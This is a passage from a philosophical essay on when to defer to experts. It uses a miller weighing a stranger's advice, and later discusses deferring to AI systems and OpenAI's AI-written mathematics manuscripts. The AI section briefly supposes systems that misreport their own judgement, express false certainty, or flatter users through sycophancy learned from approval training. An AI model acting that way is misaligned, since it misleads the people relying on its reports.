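Elga gives an argument against trusting one's own side of a disagreement. Suppose you and a friend watch a series of horse races, and you start out thinking you are equally good at seeing which horse won. Whenever you disagree, you are 70% confident you are right. After many disagreements, you will be almost certain that your friend has made most of the mistakes, and so that you are the better judge, even though nobody has told you which horse won any of the races. Elga considers this absurd and compares it to bootstrapping, the mistake Roxanne made with her fuel gauge.

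The miller makes this mistake if he assumes that his own answers are right. His figure of 60% has to come from somewhere else, such as earlier questions whose answers he later learned. He may have no such source for moral questions.

But Elga also thinks people may often give little weight to those who disagree with them. His example is Ann and Beth, who have opposite political views and disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether humans have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants, and what role rights play in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be right about it. Elga concludes that in practice people should defer most to advisers who agree with them on closely related matters.

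One might object that Ann isn't entitled to assume she is right about souls and rights, since Beth disputes those too. Elga replies that if Ann set aside her views on these questions, she would have no definite opinion left about how good Beth's judgement is. Even her views on what makes someone a good judge of ethics depend on her ethics. This seems true, and it explains why Ann doesn't have to suspend judgement, but it doesn't show that her opinions are a reliable test of an adviser's ability. Beth can dismiss Ann in the same way, and at least one of them would be mistaken about abortion.

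A person can sometimes use agreement on some questions to decide whom to trust on others. In one of Nguyen's examples, a man knows that he has poor judgement about racial sensitivity. His friend Jed has judged well on the moral questions the man can assess, so when Jed says that a planned Halloween costume is offensive, the man believes him without seeing why. He doesn't trust Jed less for disagreeing with him. But this approach requires the man to know where his own judgement is poor, and Jed's good judgement to extend to those questions.

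### How small errors grow

Nguyen suspects that morality is a cognitive island, where only experts can recognise experts. But he rejects Cholbi's conclusion that moral experts are therefore useless, because people with fairly good judgement can find people with better judgement and learn from them. He worries that people with poor judgement will use the same method and end up with advisers who make them worse, as when an enraged racist chooses other enraged racists.

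Nguyen gives no figures, but an example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that half the available advisers are right 70% of the time and the other half only 30%, on questions that nobody can check. A novice who is right 55% of the time agrees with the good advisers on 52% of questions and with the bad ones on 48%. If he compares answers for long enough, he will choose the good ones. If he then adopts the majority opinion of three good advisers whose mistakes are independent, he will be right 78% of the time.

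A novice who starts out right 45% of the time agrees slightly more often with the bad advisers. He follows three of them and ends up right 22% of the time. The two novices were ten percentage points apart and are now more than fifty-five apart. When each looks for a fourth adviser, he will find that advisers of the kind he prefers agree with him 61% of the time, up from 52%, but he cannot tell from this whether he has become more or less accurate.

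Nguyen calls this a *runaway echo chamber*. It happens when people rely on experts to correct them, choose those experts by their own judgement, and have no other way to check whether the experts are right. It can happen to people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. Someone who chooses a bad mechanic finds out when the car doesn't start. But a selfish person who finds his views brilliantly expressed in Ayn Rand's novels, to use one of Nguyen's examples, may never discover that he has chosen badly.

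One remedy would be to stop choosing and listen to everyone. Nguyen discusses a computer model by Bert Baumgaertner in which this works only if people who are more confident are also more often right. Otherwise, listening to everyone spreads the most entrenched beliefs. Nguyen also doubts that people could ignore their own judgement so completely. He thinks no test of moral expertise will satisfy everyone, since people with different moral views will choose different experts.

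### Coming to agree through study

Hermotimus might say that he no longer relies on the opinions he had at forty, because after twenty years of study he can see for himself that the Stoics are right. His agreement is good evidence that his teachers know something if it comes from insight, but it is no evidence if twenty years in any school would have made him agree with his teachers there.

Some people do learn to see more. In another of Nguyen's cases, someone thinks he has noticed everything important about a work of art until his friend Xiu points out details he missed. He looks and sees that they matter. He agrees with Xiu after she has spoken, but he does so because of what he has seen for himself.

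It can be hard to tell this from being misled. In a similar case Nguyen describes, someone's friend Judith shares his moral intuitions and explains them much better than he can. He takes this as a sign that she understands them more deeply. But the selfish reader of Ayn Rand has the same experience, and if his intuitions are bad, a good explanation will only make him more confident in them.

How the pupil feels about his earlier opinions doesn't show whether he was taught well either. Elga says the weight a person should give to a view he held years ago depends on how likely he thinks his past self was to be right. That depends partly on how much his past and present selves agree about related matters. After a religious conversion or a scientific revolution they may agree about very little, and then each would regard the other as unreliable. Hermotimus would look down on his former self whether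 the Stoics had taught him wisdom or only contempt for non-Stoics.

A better sign is whether Hermotimus responds to what people say or to who says it. Suppose someone reads him twenty passages by Stoics and Epicureans, with the authors' names switched on half of them. If he praises everything with Zeno's name on it, he has learned loyalty, but if he picks out the Stoic passages despite the names, he has at least understood the doctrine. He could understand a false doctrine equally well, just as someone who believes in a three-headed man can work out how many ears the man has. To show that he has learned something beyond the doctrine, he would have to do something that non-Stoics can recognise as good.

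In Lucian's dialogue, Lycinus recalls a quarrel between an old philosopher and a pupil's uncle. The uncle complains that the boy has seduced a neighbour's daughter and struck his mother, and that he lies more and is more conceited than a year ago. He adds that the family has no need of the puzzle the boy has learned, about a crocodile that seizes a baby. The philosopher replies that the boy would have been even worse without philosophy, and offers to let anyone who knows Stoicism examine the boy on axioms and syllogisms.

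The examination would show only that the boy had learned what his teacher taught. The uncle has the better test, because everyone involved, including the philosopher, already thought that boys shouldn't hit their mothers. The philosopher may be right that the boy would have been worse without the lessons, but they would need to compare him with similar boys who had studied something else to find out.

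The same comparison would help with beliefs. If the Stoics convinced eight in ten of their pupils and the Epicureans only three in ten of theirs, that would be some evidence for Stoicism, though the Stoics might just be better at keeping pupils.

One way to keep pupils is to stop them from taking critics seriously. "Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles" (Nguyen 2020) distinguishes epistemic bubbles, whose members merely don't hear other views, from echo chambers, whose members have learned to distrust all outside sources. A pupil in a bubble may change his mind when he hears a good objection, but a pupil in an echo chamber will take it as a sign that the critic can't be trusted. The agreement of a pupil in an echo chamber is therefore weak evidence for the doctrine, since he would probably have kept believing it even if there were strong objections to it.

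Teachers sometimes have good reason to warn pupils against bad sources, and a medical student doesn't need to listen to every quack. But a teacher who is confident that his pupils can see the truth has little reason to forbid them to question him. Hermotimus says that junior pupils must not criticise Stoic doctrine, but he lets Lycinus do so because Lycinus will learn more easily that way. He apparently doesn't notice that the same reason applies to the juniors.

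The miller also has to count the pupils who left. Hermotimus says that many people start the climb towards virtue but turn back halfway because they lose heart. Lycinus adds that some of those who stay no longer believe. They are ashamed to admit they have wasted so many years, so they hide their doubts and recruit others for company. Suppose that out of a hundred pupils, sixty leave and ten stay without believing. A visitor will meet forty people who all say the doctrine is true, although only thirty of the original hundred believe it.

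The miller doesn't have time to study Stoicism before Sunday. But if the stranger has taught in a nearby town, the miller can look there for students who quit his lessons, and ask the families of those who stayed whether those students have become easier to live with.

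## How far to defer on incomplete evidence

By Sunday the miller may have letters from other towns, a few predictions that came true, and a good impression of how the stranger treats his landlady, but none of this will make him certain. According to Premise 1 of the circularity argument, he should defer only if he has good reason to think the stranger reliable. He needs to know whether he must have such a reason before trusting the stranger, and how good it has to be before he sells his mill.

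### Trust before evidence

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued in his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. The tendency to believe is strongest in children, and experience of lies gradually limits it. This seems right about children, who would never learn enough to check anything if they had to check their parents' honesty first. Burge holds that adults may also believe what they are told unless they have stronger reasons not to.

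Premise 1 does look too strict for ordinary talk. A traveller who asks the way to the church needn't first investigate the person he asks. But being allowed to trust strangers without checking them doesn't help him choose between strangers who disagree, and it gives him little reason to believe an extraordinary claim. Suppose that one newcomer to a town in 10,000 is a sage and says so, and that only 1% of the others falsely say the same. The town will still hear about 100 false claims to wisdom for every true one.

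Another argument for default trust starts from people's trust in themselves. Zagzebski (2017), in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, holds that self-trust is more basic than reasons, because without it nobody could think that what they call reasons point to the truth. She also argues that consistent self-trust commits people to trusting others. Richard Foley similarly argues that it is very hard to trust only oneself, because other people's faculties resemble one's own. *Epistemic trust in oneself and others* replies to Foley that people have to find out by observation whom to trust and in what circumstances.

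Even if Foley is right, resemblance gives the miller reason to trust the stranger only on matters where he trusts himself, such as counting sacks. The miller doesn't trust himself to foresee fifty years of peace, and a stranger with similar faculties would be no better at it. The stranger can help only if he has an ability the miller lacks, and the argument from resemblance can't show that he does.

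Zagzebski sets a higher bar for calling somebody an authority. She thinks the miller may treat the stranger as one if he conscientiously judges that he is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the stranger believes than by working it out himself. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority*, she thinks even thermometers can be authorities in this sense. But premise 1 requires roughly the same thing, a conscientious judgement that someone is more reliable than oneself. So her argument from self-trust supports trust in general, but the miller must still find his own reasons for trusting this man.

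She offers an alternative condition, that the belief is more likely to survive the miller's own conscientious reflection if he takes it from the authority. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, objects that people in a white supremacist group can easily satisfy this, because they reflect using beliefs the group gave them. A group's teachings survive such reflection better the more insular the group is. Hermotimus, who judged Stoicism by what the Stoics had taught him, could also have satisfied the condition.

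### Acting without being sure

It may be reasonable to act on a belief that one has no right to be sure of. Augustine gives the example of children, who can't know who their parents are. They have only their mother's word about their father, and usually only the word of midwives, nurses and servants about their mother. He says nobody would blame a son for loving people who turned out not to be his parents, but a son who withheld his love from his real parents for fear they were impostors would deserve banishment. The son should act on incomplete evidence because the second mistake is much worse than the first.

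Augustine makes the same comparison about religious authority. He says that while people can't understand the truth for themselves, it is wretched to be deceived by authority but "surely more wretched not to be moved" by it. A fool will stay a fool unless he follows some authority, and the one he follows may be the right one.

This is good reasoning for someone who has only one authority to choose from and little to lose. Augustine had more to lose. He had listened to the Manichees for nearly nine years, and his argument would have given him some reason to join them in the first place. He could answer that the Manichees promised him reasons and told him not to rely on authority. But any rival church that demanded faith could use his argument unchanged.

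The sceptical Academy went further in separating action from belief. Carneades, who led it in the second century BC, held that no impression is certain but that many are probable enough to follow. Cicero illustrates this with a wise man boarding a ship for Puteoli, four miles away, in calm weather with a good helmsman and a reliable crew. He doesn't know that he will arrive, but it seems probable, so he goes. Cicero tells his Stoic-minded opponent that people who sow a crop or marry also rely only on probability.

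According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carneades wanted people to examine an impression more carefully the more it mattered. In small matters, the impression only has to be convincing. In important ones, especially those that affect happiness, he wanted people to check how well it fits with related impressions and then question it as they would cross-examine a witness. The miller should treat the sale of his mill as an important matter.

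A Stoic couldn't simply adopt this, since the Stoic sage never assents to anything uncertain, but he could choose carefully what to assent to. The ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius tells how King Ptolemy served wax pomegranates to the Stoic Sphaerus, who took them for real. The king cried out that Sphaerus had assented to a false impression. Sphaerus replied that he had assented only to its being reasonable to think they were pomegranates, which was true.

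The reply is clever, and it keeps Sphaerus free of false beliefs, but it wouldn't have kept him from biting into wax. Whether he should have bitten into the fruit depended on how likely it was to be real, how much he wanted a pomegranate and how much he minded wax.

### How probable the advice has to be

Let *p* be the probability that a piece of advice is right. Let *b* be what the miller gains by following it if it is right, and *c* what he loses by following it if it is wrong, both compared with not following it. On average, following the advice brings him

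p × b − (1 − p) × c

This is greater than zero, and he should follow the advice, when

p > c ÷ (b + c)

If the gain and the loss are equal, the threshold is 50%. If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 9 ÷ (1 + 9), or 90%, and he should reject advice that he thinks is probably right but is less than 90% sure of. If the gain is nine times the loss, the threshold is only 10%, so he can try a cheap and harmless ointment for his knee even if he doubts it will work.

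Suppose that selling the mill would gain the miller 100 coins if the stranger is right and lose him 900 if the stranger is wrong. He should then sell only if the advice is more than 90% likely to be right. Earlier, ten correct answers raised the probability that the stranger was an expert from 1% to 86%. If such an expert is right 95% of the time and anyone else half the time, the probability that the advice is right is 0.86 × 0.95 + 0.14 × 0.5, or about 89%. So the miller should keep his mill, though only by a narrow margin, even if he assumes that the stranger's skill extends to questions about selling one.

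The miller may have trouble estimating how bad the loss would be. If the stranger is right that people should want less, losing 900 coins matters less than the miller thinks. He can't settle this with the formula, because it takes his values as given. He could start with outcomes that both of them would count as losses, such as his granddaughter going hungry.

Augustine's argument about authority amounts to the same rule with a very large gain. If wisdom is worth 999 times what the miller would lose by following a false teacher, the threshold falls to 0.1%. But a teacher can lower the threshold just by promising more, and pretenders can promise as much as anyone. If two teachers promise equal rewards and each forbids the other's teaching, the miller can pursue one reward only by giving up the other. The size of the rewards then gives him no reason to prefer either teacher, so he has to judge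 which is more likely to be right.

### Buying back, waiting and asking someone else

The miller can lower the threshold by making the sale easier to undo. If the buyer lets him take the mill back within a year for a fee of 100 coins, a mistake costs him 100 coins instead of 900, and the threshold drops to 50%. But he has to notice the mistake within the year, and a year of practice in wanting less could make it harder to notice. If he would notice only half the time, a mistake costs him 500 coins on average, and the threshold is 500 ÷ 600, or about 83%.

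A second opinion leaves the threshold where it was and changes the probability. Suppose the miller thinks the advice is 80% likely to be right, so that selling would lose him 100 coins on average. He can first ask a lawyer who is right nine times in ten and makes up her own mind. If she agrees with the stranger, the odds rise from 4 to 1 to 36 to 1, or 97%, and he should sell. If she disagrees, he should keep the mill. Taking both possibilities together, he gains

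0.8 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 900 = 54

coins on average, compared with nothing if he keeps the mill without asking her. He should therefore be willing to pay her up to 54 coins. If she were right only six times in ten, her agreement would raise the probability to just 86%. He would keep the mill whatever she said, so her opinion would be worth nothing to him. The same is true if she only repeats what the stranger told her.

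If the miller would otherwise refuse the offer, he loses nothing by waiting for the lawyer, even if the buyer leaves. But if he already thinks the advice is 95% likely to be right, selling at once is worth 50 coins on average, and asking the lawyer first is worth 81 if the offer stays open. He should then sell at once if there is more than a 38% chance that the buyer will leave in the meantime. Before acting on a deadline, though, he should ask who set it, since a swindler has good reason to prevent a second opinion.

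### Letting an authority replace one's own reasons

In these calculations, an adviser's word is one piece of evidence among others. The political philosopher Joseph Raz and, following him, Zagzebski think that a genuine authority's judgement should *preempt* a person's own reasons, which means replacing them rather than being weighed alongside them. Zagzebski compares this to stopping at a red light. A driver who accepts the authority of the law stops without weighing his hurry against the risk of a fine, even though he is still in a hurry.

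Lackey quotes Raz's argument for deferring completely. Suppose a man knows that he is wrong more often than some authority. He makes up his own mind on each question, then gives the authority's answer some extra weight, and sometimes still prefers his own. He makes mistakes as often as the authority does when he follows it, and as often as he did before when he doesn't, so he would do best to follow it every time.

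In the earlier example, the miller was right on 60 questions out of 100 and the expert on 90, and she was right on 36 of the 42 on which they disagreed. If he overrules her on a third of their disagreements, without being able to tell which ones she got wrong, he loses on average twelve right answers and gains two. That leaves him with 80 right answers instead of the 90 he would have had by always deferring to her.

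Zagzebski supports the argument with experiments in which people and rats had to predict whether a green or a red light would flash next. When green came up 75% of the time, people predicted green about 75% of the time, while rats predicted it every time. The rats were therefore right 75% of the time, whereas people who mix their guesses this way can expect to be right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

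Lackey correctly replies that a person can always follow the better source without discarding their own reasons, if they find that the better source always outweighs them. Suppose the miller and the expert make independent mistakes. The expert's answer counts 9 to 1 in its own favour and the miller's counts 1.5 to 1 against it, so the odds are 6 to 1 that the expert is right. A miller who weighs the evidence properly will therefore side with her whenever they disagree, and Raz's man goes wrong because he weighs it badly.

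She also suggests that people could do even better by following an authority except when they are certain that it is wrong. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, answers that laypeople are often certain of things that are false, and that ignorance of a subject can cause their certainty. The exception would help only if the miller were right more than half the time when he was certain and the expert disagreed, and few people have kept the records they would need to check this about themselves.

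Grundmann (2021) gives a better argument for preemption in *Preemptive Authority*. Sara, a pupil, learns that Einstein denied that two events are always either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise. But Einstein knew about everyday experience too, and he was far better than Sara at judging how much it counts as evidence in physics. If she weighs it against his conclusion, she counts it twice, and her confidence moves away from the level she has reason to think is best.

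Grundmann attaches three conditions. Sara must have no reason to think that she has relevant evidence that Einstein lacks, that he has relied on reasons from outside his subject, or that the evidence allows several equally rational answers. A defender of weighing can agree with Grundmann under these conditions. Once Sara knows what Einstein concluded, her everyday experience is equally likely whether he is right or wrong. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so careful weighing gives it no weight either.

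The two views differ more over how often the conditions hold. Even Grundmann limits full preemption to cases where a layperson has strong reasons to consider someone an expert. If the evidence of expertise is weak or second-hand, he says, the expert's judgement only partly replaces the layperson's reasons. Hexsel adds that most philosophers probably don't have enough true beliefs about their subject to count as authorities, and that laypeople shouldn't simply defer to them. Neither would tell the miller to set aside his own views about how to live because the stranger disagrees.

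Preemption also leaves a person with nothing to go on if he stops trusting the authority. Lackey points out that someone who relies wholly on an authority has no need to look for evidence, listen to opponents or think the matter through. Some of the same objections apply to deferring to AI systems, and Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, also prefers weighing an AI's output with other evidence to letting it replace that evidence.

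### Absurd prescriptions and predatory doctors

The best-known test case for preemption is a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life. Almost everybody thinks the patient should refuse, but if the doctor's judgement has replaced all of his own reasons, it is hard to see what reason he has left to refuse. Zagzebski answers that the patient presumably puts more trust in his belief that he shouldn't take so many pills than in his belief that the doctor is an authority, so he can stop regarding the doctor as one. Lackey objects that comparing these two beliefs still involves weighing his own reasons against the doctor's judgement, which preemption is supposed to rule out.

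Grundmann agrees that Zagzebski can't defend preemption this way. He compares the patient to someone who sees widgets that look red and then learns that they are under a red lamp. The widgets' red appearance, however vivid, is no longer evidence that they are red, and it can't be evidence that there is no lamp. Likewise, the patient can't use his own medical opinions against the doctor who has preempted them.

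But Grundmann holds that an authority preempts only reasons within its own subject. The patient can still reason that he would have heard of such prescriptions if doctors gave them, so most doctors probably disagree with this doctor. He can also use logic if the doctor contradicts himself, and he can reject a doctor's assurance that he isn't in pain, because he feels his pain and the doctor doesn't.

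A patient who lives in an isolated community with no news of other doctors may have no such reason to object. Grundmann accepts that it could then be rational for the patient to believe that he should take the pills. He adds that the stakes may be too high for one opinion to justify either believing the doctor or following his advice. But he admits that this would also apply to an ordinary-sounding treatment with equally high stakes.

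Grundmann accepts this result because experts often say things that sound absurd but are true. For example, if a rope fits tightly around the equator, adding 12 metres to it lets it hang 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round. In another of his examples, a game-show contestant chooses one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors, which doesn't have the car behind it. Switching to the remaining door raises the contestant's chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, yet about 85% of people don't switch.

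These examples show that sounding absurd is poor evidence of error in geometry and probability, where untrained intuition often fails, but they don't show that it is poor evidence everywhere. Competent doctors very rarely prescribe anything like 4,000 pills an hour, so such a prescription makes it much more likely that something has gone wrong with the doctor. A patient who has dealt with several doctors knows this without studying medicine, and Grundmann could perhaps count it as a reason from outside medicine.

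Lackey raises a more disturbing problem in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*. As Hexsel reports, one of her examples is a gynaecologist who used his medical authority to sexually assault thousands of patients over thirty years. When a patient raised a concern, he could assure her that the procedure was standard practice. If his word preempts the patient's own reasons, it seems she ought to believe him.

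Hexsel replies that preemption applies to what an expert believes, and this doctor doesn't believe what he says. If the assault has already begun when he gives his assurance, the patient has good reason to think he is lying, so his assurance preempts nothing. This reply works when the patient can see that something is wrong, but it is harder to apply if the doctor reassures her first. What happens next may look wrong to her only because of her beliefs about what a normal examination involves, and his assurance was supposed to replace those beliefs. Weighing handles this case more easily, because it lets her count everything she sees and feels, both for and against him. She can also ask for another doctor.

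### When a good adviser recommends something monstrous

Suppose the town doctor has given the miller excellent advice for twenty years. During an outbreak of fever, he tells the miller to nail shut a house with a sick family of five inside and let nobody bring them food. He says this is the only way to save the town.

If the miller weighs all his evidence, the order itself counts against the doctor. Suppose the miller was 99% sure before the order that the doctor was sound. Suppose also that a sound doctor would give such an order once in 100,000 consultations, and a doctor who had gone mad or taken a bribe would give it once in 100. An unsound doctor is then 1,000 times as likely as a sound one to give the order, so the probability that the doctor is sound falls from 99% to about 9%. The doctor's twenty good years don't prevent this drop, because in that time the miller never heard him say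 anything that an unsound doctor would be so much more likely to say.

Zagzebski would let the miller withdraw his trust if he is more certain that starving the family is wrong than that the doctor is an authority. But if he reflects conscientiously and still thinks the doctor is the better guide, she says he has reason to obey. Lackey finds this unacceptable because some people do keep trusting leaders who teach them terrible things.

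Grundmann would tell the miller not to reject the order just because it horrifies him, and to look for reasons from outside medicine. The miller could ask a doctor in the next town, or find out whether somebody stands to inherit the house. Knowing about fevers also doesn't give the doctor special authority on whether it is right to starve five people, so the miller can use his own moral judgement about that.

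This last reason no longer applies if the order comes from someone the miller accepts as a moral expert. Lackey imagines a trusted pastor who teaches that women are morally inferior to men. Grundmann admits that if the community is isolated and knows of no moral expert who disagrees, its members should rationally believe the pastor, although the pastor is wrong, but he regards this as an ordinary case of rational people being mistaken. This seems a serious drawback of the theory, since the women in the congregation have plenty of evidence about their own moral abilities.

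The threshold rule doesn't settle the miller's case by itself either. Suppose he counts only lives, and the doctor says that nailing up the house will save 200 people at the cost of the five inside. The net gain is 195 lives if the doctor is right and the loss is five if he is wrong, so the threshold is only 2.5%. If the miller still gives the doctor a 9% chance of being right, the rule would require him to nail up the house.

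Most people would say that he may not starve a family, even if the formula recommends it. He can use the rule only to choose among things he is allowed to do. Even someone who thinks only the number of lives matters should compare the order with the best alternative, not just with doing nothing. The miller could keep the family indoors and pass bread through the window. If that stops the fever nearly as well, starving them gains almost nothing, and the threshold rises to nearly 100%.

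Some advice that sounds monstrous is good. In Boston in 1721, the doctor Zabdiel Boylston deliberately infected healthy people, including his own son, with smallpox to protect them from a worse case, and many townspeople were outraged. About one in forty of his patients died, compared with about one in seven of those who caught the disease naturally. But people could count those deaths, and Boylston had begun with only three patients. The miller can't test the doctor's order on a small scale, so he should send a rider to the next town and keep the family fed until the rider returns.

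## AI systems whose judgement people cannot check

Suppose the miller's granddaughter inherits the mill and gets an offer of her own. She asks an AI system instead of a stranger and gets a confident answer within seconds. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule for a more extreme case, in which the system is far more intelligent than any human. According to the EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference*, the rule is that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours.

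This is a good reason to defer only if people can find out what the system believes. The principle therefore assumes both that the system judges better than people do and that it reports its judgement faithfully. Suppose a system reaches the right answer to yes-or-no questions 99% of the time, but one time in five reports the opposite of the answer it reached. Its reports are then right only 79% of the time (0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.2). A human adviser who judges correctly 90% of the time and reports faithfully 98% of the time is right 88% of the time. Perfect judgement would raise the system's figure only to 80%. Its false reports might also cluster on the questions with the highest stakes, in which case a year of small questions wouldn't reveal the problem.

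A report can also mislead people about how sure they should be. Schliesser's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao complaining that AI tools usually give no good indication of how confident they are, or always express complete certainty. A mathematician who offers a guess can say it is a guess. Without that signal, the granddaughter can't tell which of the system's answers are worth checking.

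Training may also change what a system reports. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* describes two ways this could happen. Developers have an incentive to train away any concerns a system might raise about AI development, and a system may tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Unlike human flattery, sycophancy could arise without anyone intending it if developers train a system on users' approval.

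### Instruments and authorities

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system is something one can defer to at all. Amber Ross's *AI and the expert* compares opaque AI systems with human specialists, who often can't explain their reasoning to laypeople. People still treat the specialists' judgements as well grounded, so demanding more of a machine may be a double standard.

Eloïse Boisseau rejects the comparison between human experts and AI systems. In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (2026), she denies that non-experts should trust both blindly just because both are opaque to some degree. In a talk, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, she also objects to describing AI systems as "making decisions" or "issuing diagnoses". Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority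 and trust, not that it is an expert, so they think Boisseau's objections fail. They also think that something could be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

Opacity alone probably doesn't rule out trusting an AI system, since the townspeople could trust an astronomer's eclipse dates without following his calculations. But other specialists can usually follow a specialist's reasoning even when his patient can't, and they examined him before he got his licence. Nobody can yet follow most of what happens inside a large AI system, including the people who built it, so outsiders have to rely more on results.

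Ferrario and colleagues argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that expertise requires a kind of understanding that AI systems lack. They hold that a person who uses a system properly can form a hybrid with it, and that the hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. This may well describe a radiologist with a good imaging program, but it helps the granddaughter less, because the hybrid would depend on her to judge when to accept the system's answers.

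Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that people can rely on an AI system but can't trust it, because it can't take responsibility for what it produces. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) defends Sam Baron's more permissive view that a sound inductive basis is enough for trust, even in a system nobody can explain. For the decision about the mill, whether we call this "trust" matters less than how likely the answer is to be right. Responsibility may still affect that likelihood, because a doctor who could lose her licence has a reason to be careful. A company can bear some of the same responsibility for its AI system if the law requires it to.

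### Weighing the output with other evidence

Lange assumes that some AI systems could be authorities and asks whether their output should preempt a user's own reasons. He thinks the usual objections to preemption are stronger for AI systems. A user who has seen a system's impressive success rates may assume that its output already takes into account everything she knows. A human authority may hesitate or contradict himself when a question is beyond his competence, but a system may give no such sign. A doctor who replaces her own diagnosis with a system's unexplained output gives up her reasons without getting new ones.

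Lange instead proposes that people defer by default to a system of proven reliability. They would withhold or reconsider deference in four cases: when the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or when the user has reasons that the system plausibly hasn't considered.

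The last case is easier to handle with a machine than with a busy doctor, because the granddaughter can add her reasons to the question and ask again, as Lange suggests. The first case matters more. Nobody has validated a system on fifty-year treaties or on how to live, so under Lange's rule she should not defer to one on either. He thinks few current systems qualify as authorities, though some narrow medical imaging systems come close because they have had rigorous clinical validation.

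He also expects his rule to keep human experts in practice, since they must stay alert for exceptions. This seems optimistic, because a doctor who defers by default and finds an exception once in two hundred cases may get very little practice at diagnosis from the other 199.

### Proofs that a computer can check

People can sometimes accept an AI system's mathematical answer without treating the system as an authority. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely written. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they fall into 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have proofs in Lean,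 a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

If a result has a Lean proof, it doesn't matter how often the model failed on other problems or whether it would lie about a treaty. But with any formal proof, someone has to check that it proves the right thing. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a Lean proof. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written paper. A reader who relied on the Lean check would therefore not have verified the proof in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs.

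A company's announcement of a result can also be misleading even when a formal proof shows that the result is correct. In August, OpenAI announced ten new mathematical results. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's statement that the model had formalised each argument in Lean. OpenAI also said that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them.

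### The manuscripts without such proofs

For more than half of the main results in the October release, readers have only an ordinary written argument. OpenAI wrote of an earlier set of research problems that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). Within a day of the October release, the company withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*).

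The accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it, while Infobae credits outside experts. The answer affects how far to trust the manuscripts that nobody outside the company has read yet. If the audit catches serious errors, a manuscript that passes it is more likely to be right, but passing is weaker evidence if outsiders had to catch this one.

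Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly severe ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. An invented example shows why this would help. Suppose a model attempts 4,000 problems and solves 400. If 5% of the other 3,600 attempts produce a false proof that looks convincing, the company will publish 180 false results with the 400 true ones, and 69% of what it publishes will be right. If only 1% do, it will publish 36 false results, and 92% will be right. Readers who see only the published results can't tell which case applies.

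The results with Lean proofs don't settle this either. If OpenAI had chosen 42% of the results at random and then tried to formalise them, the success rate would be good evidence about the rest. But a correct proof is easier to formalise than a false one, so the results without a Lean proof may be more likely to be wrong than those with one. Their proofs may also just be longer, or belong to fields that Lean doesn't yet cover well.

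Some readers couldn't understand the papers well enough to check them. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?* that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems incomprehensible. She also asked ChatGPT, running an older OpenAI model, about at least one prominent result, and the answer was that it was a serious hallucination. That answer may be right, but the older model might call any result that surprising a hallucination. Lee could test this by asking it about results that have Lean proofs. If it rejected those just as often, its verdict would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.

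Schliesser expects this difficulty to grow. He argues that as AI systems solve the easier problems, the remaining ones will be in areas that people understand less well, and fewer people will have the skill to check the answers. Most mathematicians will then be novices about most of the new results and will have to decide which colleagues to believe.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results and invited outside experts to examine and explain two of them. One was a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which sets a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain logic problem. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that the reviewers include two of the people who proposed the hypothesis, and that they stressed they weren't certifying the result. The day before, an independent panel of mathematicians had advised AI companies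 not to choose in advance who receives results first, because this leads to "borrowed reputation" and biased selection. The panel's worry is much like the one about the schoolmaster who vouches for the stranger, except that here the company would also choose who vouches for it.

OpenAI published the disproof with a Lean proof, so people can believe it without relying on the reviewers' reputation. But the company has kept private its 1,147-page proof of the third result, which concerns the mathematical foundations of a theory in physics, while five physicists decide whether they are convinced.

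### Debates before a weaker judge

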